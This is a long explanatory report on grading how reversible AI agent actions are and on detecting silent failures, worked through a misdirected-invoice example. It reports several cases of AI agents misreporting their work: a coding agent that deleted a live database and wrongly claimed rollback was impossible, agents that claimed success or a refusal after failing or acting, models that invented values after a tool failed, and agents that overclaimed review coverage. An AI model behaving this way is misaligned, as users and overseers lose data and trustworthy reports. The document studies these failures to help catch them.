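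It is also unclear whether the search caused the gains. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. For a weak model on these tasks, blocking almost every change seems to have worked about as well as searching for ways to undo them. POLAR also never carried out the inverses it found, so the results do not show that any would have worked.

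The third method combines a fixed rule with a model's judgement. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is marked "maybe", because a click may open a menu or buy a car. For "maybe" actions, a language model reads the proposed action and its history and decides whether to ask the user, with instructions to ask if it is unsure.

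With the default settings, none of 24 staged attacks succeeded. The prototype also ran its agents in isolated containers, gave them a browser with no saved logins and asked users to approve plans, so this result doesn't establish how good the judge is. In a separate study, six of 12 users thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. The judge's instructions cover harm and privacy as well as irreversibility, so its answer is not really a grade of reversibility.

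For an office with a short, stable list of tools, a registry is the best of the three, and a search like POLAR's could help the people who write the registry find recovery paths to test. A model's judgement is most useful for clicks and free-form code, whose effects nobody can list in advance. It is safer to let the model raise a grade than lower one, since a mistaken reduction may lead to data loss, which is worse than the extra approval a mistaken increase requires.

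A lenient grade can also change how an agent behaves. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that matched two records, but the search showed only one of them and a count of two. For 13 of the older models they tested, they then described the action as reversible and added a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The policy for R1 is to act and then notify, so the software around the model should send the notification.

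### The agent's own account of what can be undone

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the rollback had worked.

The data was recoverable when the agent said it was not, though accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credited the product's checkpoints (saved earlier states) and said the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible. Both accounts may be true if Lemkin started the rollback by hand.

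The agent at PocketOS made the opposite error. By its own later account, it guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, so there is no fixed bias to correct for. Agents can also be wrong about whether they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

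A user who is wrongly told that recovery is impossible may give up on the data, or start rebuilding and overwrite the copy that would have saved it. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before it answers. That should help, but documentation describes what the product is meant to recover, and a particular backup may be missing or damaged. Confirming that the data can be recovered requires a completed restore, or at least a record from the backup system that the copy exists and is readable.

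### Severity, time and accumulation

Reversibility is separate from severity. A birthday message sent to the wrong client is R4 but hardly matters. Cancelling a machine order may be R2, even with a €400,000 fee, because the contract fixes the fee. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using their classes to measure severity, though they mix the two slightly themselves by putting all changes to access rights and availability in R3. It is better to record the grade and the loss that would remain after recovery in separate columns.

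The cost of undoing an action usually rises with time. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent. Cancelling an order before it ships costs 1 unit, and returning it afterwards costs 10. To get back to the state before the order, the agent must also search for the item and put it back in the basket, which adds 2 units. The total is therefore 3 units before shipping and 12 after.

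Those are the costs if everything goes well. The item may go out of stock while the agent is trying to put it back, and the agent then has to search again, perhaps many times. Canonaco and colleagues separate the lowest possible cost of recovery from the highest. For the order, the lowest is 12 units and the highest has no limit. They suggest that a person should approve any action whose recovery cost has no acceptable guaranteed limit. The distinction is easy to miss because "the shop gives refunds" can mean that it must or that it usually does.

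A grade should carry an expiry time. Deleted Railway volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, and backups last only as long as someone keeps them. Even a snapshot that lasts for years becomes harder to use over time, because restoring it would erase the work people have added since.

Actions that can each be mostly undone can also add up to a large permanent loss. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered spending a day, and it could recover an average of 75% of a purchase. When a price alert led the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but unrecovered spending averaged 2.4 times the daily limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times.

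Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget that charges each purchase for the loss likely to remain after recovery and blocks further purchases when it runs out. In their simulation, the charge was 52% of the price, which the actual loss would exceed only one time in 20. The budget kept every run within the limit as long as the charges were right. When the alert also cut the average recovery to 25%, the total loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though the budget appeared intact. The same weakness is plausible in practice, since a supplier that accepts one cancellation may refuse 50 on the same afternoon.

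In the invoice office, the limit might be staff time. If the payment service pays one regular supplier twice, a clerk can probably arrange a credit in half an hour. If it pays all 2,000 invoices twice, the same work takes 1,000 hours, or 125 working days for one clerk. POLAR's weakest-step score would be the same in both cases, because 2,000 steps with the same score rate no worse than one.

### Grading the invoice before and after 16:00

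The grades below are for the whole office, including its staff, and for the €4,800 payment the model has addressed to the delivery company.

| Time | What recovery takes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 to 15:00 | Someone corrects the account in the office's database | R1 |
| 15:00 to 15:45 | The employee with access removes the payment from the closed list | R1 |
| 15:45 to 16:00 | Someone stops the whole file, and 1,999 other payments are late | R2, if the office accepts the delay |
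| After 16:00 | The payee agrees to return the money | R4 |

The sum at risk is €4,800 throughout. If the grades covered only the payment service, the second row would be R3, because a person would have to remove the payment for the software.

The last row is R4 because the grade reflects the worst effect. The office has to grade the payment before it knows who will receive it, and it may recover nothing if the payee refuses to return the money. The row could also be R3, since the office could recover the money through an outside process and many companies would return money that isn't theirs. A second payment to a regular supplier is a better candidate for R3, because the supplier has a reason to stay on good terms.

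If the office wants its software to apply the lower grade automatically whenever the payee is a known supplier, the software would have to check the account number against a record that the model cannot change. It could not rely on the model to identify the account's owner, because the model wrongly matched this account to the stationery supplier.

The R1 grade in the first two rows also offers less protection than it appears to. The office has more than six hours to correct the account, but the failure is silent, so nothing prompts anyone to check. If nobody notices by 15:45, this easy correction is no longer possible, and at 16:00 the payment becomes R4 without anyone making another decision.

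## How models fail silently and how the error reaches an action

The model put the wrong account on the stationery invoice when it chose between two numbers on the page, but other failures could lose the office the same €4,800. A silent failure can begin in the data a model receives, its prediction, a tool it calls, what it writes when a tool returns nothing useful, or its report of what it has done.

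| Where the failure begins | What might happen in the office | What the next component receives |
|---|---|---|
| Input unlike the training data | A supplier switches to a layout the model has never processed | An account number, as usual |
| Confident wrong prediction | The model gives the delivery company's account a score of 0.98 | An account number with a high score |
| Tool that returns a plausible wrong result | A supplier search ignores the town and finds a company with the same name | The account of a real company |
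| Value invented after a tool fails | The supplier database returns a blank and the model supplies a number | A number that seems to come from the database |
| False report of completion | An agent reports that it has corrected the account but never saved the change | A message that the problem is solved |

In each case the next component receives something it can process, so it carries on.

### Inputs unlike the training data

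A predictive model learns from past cases which inputs tend to go with which outcomes. When a new case is unlike any of the past cases, the model still calculates a score in the same way. Unless the developers have added a separate check, nobody can tell from the score that the case was unfamiliar.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. It estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

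In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model achieved 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

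The model raised no alert in 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. A false alarm wastes a nurse's time, but the nurse discovers the error, whereas a missed case looks the same on the screen as a healthy patient.

The problem came from Epic's definition of sepsis as well as from unfamiliar patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Singh thinks this definition is of little use to a hospital, but doesn't consider Epic's analysis wrong.

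Later studies show that the result depends heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies for a result of 0.65 and attributed almost all the variation between them to real differences rather than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

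Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. It is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
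| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

At the setting used in the second row, the model catches 60% of the cases and misses the other 40%. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the second version can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

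Some of the second version's performance may also come from doctors' own suspicions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at another health system without showing anyone the scores. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in its training, it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often an early response to suspected sepsis. The evidence is mixed, because the AUROC did not fall when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off instead.

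### Confident wrong predictions

A model's score may not be a probability, though people tend to read it as one. Dutta and colleagues note that a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The same score can also mean different things in different places. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more patients, and the software would have appeared to work normally.

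A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 99% of its predictions at 0.99 are correct. Suppose the invoice office reviews only proposals that score below 0.95, and 1,900 of the day's 2,000 proposals score 0.99. The office reviews none of those 1,900. About 19 of them are wrong if the model is well calibrated, and 57 are wrong if only 97% of them are right.

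A model can also give a wrong answer a high score because it has no right answer to choose. Many models divide 100% among a fixed list of options. If the office's model has to match each invoice to an existing supplier, it will match an invoice from a new company to one of them too. The score may be high only because the other suppliers on the list fit even worse.

### Tools that return a plausible wrong result

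When a program queries an online service, the response includes a status code. Code 200 means that the server handled the request, but the server may have misunderstood it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give the example of a commercial service that finds people by job and company size. They searched for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees:

| Job entered | Company size entered | People found |
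|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | nothing | 160,884 |

All four responses had status code 200 and no error message. The service didn't recognise "vice_president", so it found nobody. It didn't recognise the hyphen in the company size either, but it ignored that filter and returned everyone. Zero results might make a careful reader suspicious, whereas 160,884 results look like a successful search.

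Whether a service fails silently depends largely on whether its owner lists the permitted values in a form that software can check or describes them only in prose. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule written only in prose failed silently. In a separate survey of 2,501 public service descriptions, 40% contained at least one rule written only in prose.

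Li and colleagues gave search tasks to 12 models. One service accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. In 88 attempts, no model chose a name the service accepted. After the researchers added the full list to the machine-readable description, the models made no such mistakes in 89 attempts.

The models rarely detected the problem. In 94 tasks that ended with an empty result, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these tasks the answer was that no such people existed, and in 12% it was an invented figure. Most answers included some caution, but the user had even less information than the model for working out what had gone wrong.

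A model can also change the request to fit the tool. One car search tool described its options as "used" or "new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The search returned real cars, but not the ones the user wanted. Because the service worked correctly, only someone who knew the original request could spot the mistake.

The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used to reach these services, and their tests with models covered only three vendors, so the 41% is not a general rate. The comparison between 88 failures and none is stronger evidence because they changed only the description.

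The software between an application and a model can fail silently too. Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (2026), a small catalogue by two employees of a company in this business, describes one such failure, in which two processes handle the same conversation at once and the second overwrites what the first saved. The model then answers from an incomplete conversation, while every request returns code 200, which means success.

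### Values invented after a tool fails

A tool may also return nothing usable. The model should then report that it couldn't get the value, but it can easily make one up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about bank balances, stock levels, medical results and other data in fictional company systems. The model had to call a tool, which always failed. The main results cover 688 questions and one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

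The model gave a dishonest answer to 14.1% of the questions. Nearly all of these answers presented an unsupported value as real, and the rest gave a false reason for refusing. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool signalled that it had failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0% |
| Status "ok", with the response cut off | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
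| Status "ok", with the required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", with out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model was most likely to give a misleading answer when something else, such as unreadable text, appeared in place of the value. It sometimes made up a value and sometimes returned the unreadable text as the answer.

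Sethi and colleagues also tested a short prompt instruction that required the model to write a line before answering, stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. The extra line probably helps because it gives the model something acceptable to write other than a value. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

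Three other models showed the same general pattern in less complete tests. The tools were simple stand-ins, so the study doesn't show how often real tools fail in these ways. Still, the 0% in the first row suggests a fix that doesn't depend on the model. The harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's tool calls, could turn a blank or unreadable result into an explicit error, or withhold answers based on suspect results, as *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes.

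### False reports of completion

False success occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. An agent can write "your refund has been processed" without calling the refund tool, because the message and the tool call are separate outputs. Anyone who reads only the message will think the refund was made.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed. In the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the system, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed shop runs. These false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and shop runs.

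In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system, the share was only 3%. An agent may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The 3% represents just 15 cases in one type of business, which differs from the other two in other ways as well.

Advani also studied 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, shopping, payments and similar apps. The agents recorded success or failure in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. They recorded success in 75.8% of these failed runs. A typical agent looked up some information, changed nothing and marked the task as done. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani excluded agent designs that always record success.

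The share of failures that are false successes varies widely between models. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Newer models still overstate how much they have checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking them to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full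 review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

If the invoice office asked an agent to check the day's 2,000 payments, the agent could look at only 1,200 and report that all the accounts were correct. The clerk reading the report would have no reason to open the other 800.

Agents that control robots also often fail to report their own failures. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents controlling robots that handled objects. The agents had to judge from camera images and sensors whether they had succeeded. Astra reported failure after 70% of its failed attempts, compared with 37% and 29% for two systems based on Opus models. Some of the remaining attempts ended before the agent reported anything, so not all of them were false claims of success.

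### Whether another AI can spot a false report

Many companies use a second language model to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several sets of instructions, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to accept confident closing messages as accurate, and were more likely to mark a run as failed if the agent had reported failure than if it had falsely reported success. On AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, the best AUROC was 0.54.

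Advani got better results with much simpler statistical classifiers, trained on the wording of tau2-bench conversations and on the sequence of tool calls in AppWorld. On tasks not used in training, the classifiers scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If a reviewer had time to read only 10% of the tau2-bench runs, the runs picked by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

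However, half of the runs the tau2-bench classifier flagged at that level were false alarms. When Advani trained it on the airline runs and used it on the shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The classifier could help an office decide which reports to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only check on whether a payment has gone through.

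Newer models seem to be better at this than Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They then gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. With a one-line request instead of the guide, it scored about 80%.

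These figures can't be compared directly with an AUROC, and programming leaves a more detailed record than most office work. But they suggest that Advani's low scores are due more to the judges available at the time than to a permanent limit. A judge needs evidence to check the agent's report against, and a record of the agent's actions may not show what happened in an outside system.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

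Laboratory tests show how often an agent fails on a given task, but not how long a failure lasts in daily use or who notices it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) tracked failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

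About 70% of the failures were found because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. This makes the tests look somewhat less effective than they were, because any fault they caught never became a silent incident. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 of them from recurring.

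The incidents all come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the percentages may be quite different elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with the help of an AI model that had also worked on the system, and failures nobody noticed are missing from the record. The detailed histories are more useful than the percentages because they show how a small fault turned into something a person might believe.

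In one incident, a malformed character in text the system had collected broke a request, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the same channel that the next program read its data from, so the system stored the message as a research finding. A language model assigned to look for patterns in the findings then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the owner in a routine digest.

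Wu divides such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, which keeps people from noticing the problem. Here the trigger was the bad character, the amplifier was the shared channel, and the concealer was the fluent analysis. Fixing only the trigger achieves little, because another bad character or a network fault will eventually occur. A one-line change that sent log messages to a separate channel broke this chain.

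Programs can also lose error details as they pass them along. An evening digest failed two days in a row because a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included that reason, but each of the three programs that relayed it dropped some of the detail. The owner saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which was accurate but didn't identify the cause.

### From the model to the bank

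An error can pass through a model, other software, a person and an actuator (the component that produces the physical or financial effect). Each may absorb the error, pass it on, make it larger or remove the signs of it.

Ordinary checks catch errors that look wrong but let through plausible ones. A European bank account number includes two check digits, so the payment software can reject the number if a model misreads one digit. The same check would accept a valid number for the wrong account, such as the delivery company's.

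Suppose the model gives the delivery company's account a score of 0.55 and the stationery supplier's account 0.45. These scores give almost no basis for choosing between the accounts, and someone who saw both would probably check the invoice.

| Component | What it does, as designed | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes the account with the higher score | It begins, along with a sign of doubt |
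| Payment service | Copies the account into a list that has no column for scores | It loses the sign of doubt |
| Payee-name check | Is unavailable today and returns a blank | It gets past the component most likely to catch it |
| Payment service | Removes payments marked as mismatches and keeps the rest | It now looks like a payment that passed the check |
| Employee with access to the closed list | Looks for unfamiliar suppliers and unusual amounts | It stays, since the supplier and the amount are both right |
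| Bank | Pays the account number in the signed file | It becomes a payment |

Each component meets its own specification, but none is required to keep other companies' accounts out of the file. The name check comes closest to doing this, but the payment service treats a missing check as approval.

Coding agents also fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 coding-agent runs and found 170 silent failures, in which the code could pass its tests while failing to meet security requirements. When several agents worked in sequence, an omission by one could carry through to later stages.

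The error could also grow. If the payment service saves each account it pays as the supplier's usual one, it will send the next stationery invoice to the delivery company even if the model reads that invoice correctly. With one €4,800 invoice a week, the office would misdirect €28,800 in six weeks. A formatting fault could spread much faster. In one of Wu's incidents, a model left out a line, and a program that identified lines by position put all the later values in the wrong fields. If the payment service read the day's proposals this way, one missing account number could attach the wrong account to every invoice after it.

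The office would not find the mistake in its records either. The bank statement, the payment file and the model's proposals would all match, because they contain the same wrong account. The office would probably learn of the mistake from the stationery supplier, whose reminder might arrive weeks after the bank had paid the delivery company.

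## Detecting silent failure before the damage accumulates

While the invoice office waits for the stationery supplier's reminder, the same fault could misdirect payments to many other suppliers. The time available to detect an error depends on how long the action can still be undone. For a single payment, the deadline is 15:45, when the payment service signs the file. For a deleted Railway volume, it is 48 hours after deletion. Detecting the fault after the deadline can only limit further errors.

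### Service health and correct output

Operators usually watch whether a service is running, how quickly it responds and how often it returns an error. These measurements would be the same if every account number in its output were wrong. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), common monitoring tools count a request as a success if it returns code 200 within the time limit, even if the answer is made up.

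In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and rated 53% of them silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj estimates that operators notice server failures within eight hours, because these produce errors, but take from a day to several weeks to notice changes in a model's behaviour. The 53% is not a reliable rate for planning, because incidents that reach a court or a regulator are not typical, and at least one of Bajaj's sources, the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, does not concern AI.

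*Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that calculating a safety check's miss rate and false alarm rate requires examples for which someone has independently established the right answer. If a check blocks 1% of payments, that 1% is neither rate, though it is easy to misread as one.

### Evidence that an output is right

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses | When the office would have it |
|---|---|---|---|
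| Independent read of the system's state | An action that did not happen, or differs from the report of it | A wrong instruction that the system carried out correctly | Seconds after the action |
| Invariant (a rule that every correct result obeys) | Results that contradict each other | Errors that obey the rule | Before release |
| Second source, such as a separate supplier record | A difference between the two | Errors in both, and suppliers with no record | Before release |
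| Delayed outcome, such as a complaint | Errors that somebody notices and reports | Errors that nobody reports | Days or weeks later |
| Test for shifted inputs | Broad changes in the incoming data | Rare errors and faults in the model | Once enough data has arrived |

The simplest way to catch a false report of success is to check the system's state independently. If an agent reports that it has corrected an account, the harness can look up the account. The lookup avoids relying on an AI judge, which may accept a confident report, but it doesn't show that the new account is the right one.

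An action that never happened leaves nothing to inspect, so somebody has to list what should have happened. In one incident Wu documented, a daily job had passed its tests and been registered, but nobody had added it to the schedule, so it never ran and produced no log that might have revealed the failure. The system now compares its list of jobs with the schedule. The invoice office could similarly compare the number of invoices it scanned with the number of payments in the file.

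Monitoring software must also distinguish between finding nothing and being denied access. In Wu's longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools, and the monitoring software recorded the tools' empty output as normal.

A second source is most useful when it doesn't depend on the first. A second model reading the same invoice may choose the same wrong account, but a supplier record that the model cannot change would contain the right one.

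Delayed outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they depend on someone affected noticing and complaining. The stationery supplier has a reason to ask for its €4,800, but the delivery company that received the money may say nothing.

AI companies also depend on complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Users reported worse answers early that month, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. By then two more faults were appearing. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

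Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

In spring 2026, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes to the company's coding product, which lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and it had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Another was an instruction to write more briefly, which had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed that it caused a 3% drop in one test.

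To find such problems without waiting for a complaint, Wu spent 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user would. These readings kept turning up more problems than the automatic checks did. An AI reviewer that read the previous day's output also found real faults, but one of its own faults made it report missing text when nothing was missing.

### Tests for shifted inputs

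A shift test compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the training data, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't require the correct outputs for those inputs, so it is useful where outcomes take weeks to arrive. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that a model's measured performance did not reliably indicate whether its inputs had changed, so an organisation may need to monitor both.

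False alarms are a serious problem when a test runs every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tried five common tests over simulated periods of 30 days. The Population Stability Index sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With no real change in the data, they raised alarms on this many days out of 30:

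| Records per day | Population Stability Index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. A third test, maximum mean discrepancy, raised hardly any false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. These results come from changing one variable in one dataset, which is a reason for an organisation to try a test on its own data before relying on it.

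The number of records in each comparison also affects the delay. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches generally made detection more reliable, but they take longer to collect and process. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a system for monitoring models that screen for unsafe content. With the smaller of two batch sizes, the system detected a shift after an average of 40 steps instead of 46, but raised slightly more false alarms. Overall, it detected 86.8% of shifts without also raising a false alarm on matching unshifted data.

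Many shifts do no harm, such as a supplier redesigning its invoices without making them harder to read. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a monitor intended to ignore such changes. It samples many slightly different versions of the model's final layer and records how often the most divergent version disagrees with the original on familiar data. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the disagreement on new data is higher than almost all the recorded values. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for harm more directly, by checking whether the model's average error exceeds its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance.

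Shift tests would probably not help the office if a faulty model update made 0.5% of the accounts wrong, because the invoices would not have changed. The office could test the model's outputs instead, but with 2,000 payments on each of two days, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only gaps of about four percentage points or more at its usual threshold. Errors in 0.5% of payments can produce a gap of at most half a point.

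### How many wrong payments go out

The damage from a silent failure depends on four quantities:

**harmful commitments = volume × error rate × share uncaught × time to detection**

The uncaught share is the proportion of errors that pass every check before the commit point. Time to detection should be measured until someone stops the faulty component, since an alarm that nobody acts on doesn't prevent anything.

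Suppose the office's update makes 0.5% of accounts wrong. At 2,000 payments a day, that is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 wrong payments a day. No check catches them before release, and suppliers begin to complain after 15 working days, by which time 10 × 15 = 150 wrong payments have gone out.

Now suppose a clerk audits 100 randomly chosen payments each day after the bank has received the file, comparing each account with the one the supplier is known to use. Each payment has a 99.5% chance of being right, so the chance that all 100 are right is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The audit finds at least one error on the other 39% or so of days. Detection takes 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.5 days, on average, and about 25 wrong payments have gone out by then.

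That average includes some much longer waits. About one time in 12, the audit finds nothing for five days, and 50 payments are lost. The calculation also assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong account. If the clerk overlooked a third of them, the average would rise to 3.5 days and 35 payments. The office would have to audit about 600 payments to have a 95% chance of finding an error on the first day.

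Random audits are slow to find rare errors. An audit of one payment in 20 lets through about 20 such errors on average before it finds one. If the update affected only one payment a day, that would take about 20 days, which is longer than suppliers take to complain.

The office could instead have software compare every account with a separate supplier record at 15:00 and hold the payment if they differ. Suppose this check misses 2% of the wrong accounts. Of the 10 wrong payments on the first day, an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 would go out, and the mismatches the check caught would reveal the faulty update that afternoon.

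| Control | Share uncaught before release | Time to detection | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' complaints | 100% | 15 days | 150 |
| Audit of 100 payments a day, after release | 100% | 2.5 days | 25 |
| Check of every account, before release | 2% | 1 day | 0.2 |

The full check may also take less work. If 1% of correct payments fail it because a supplier is new or has changed banks, staff have about 20 false alarms a day to resolve, compared with 100 payments to audit. But the check depends on an accurate supplier record, so the payment service must not overwrite that record with the accounts it pays. A small audit against the suppliers' own documents is still worth keeping in case the record is wrong.

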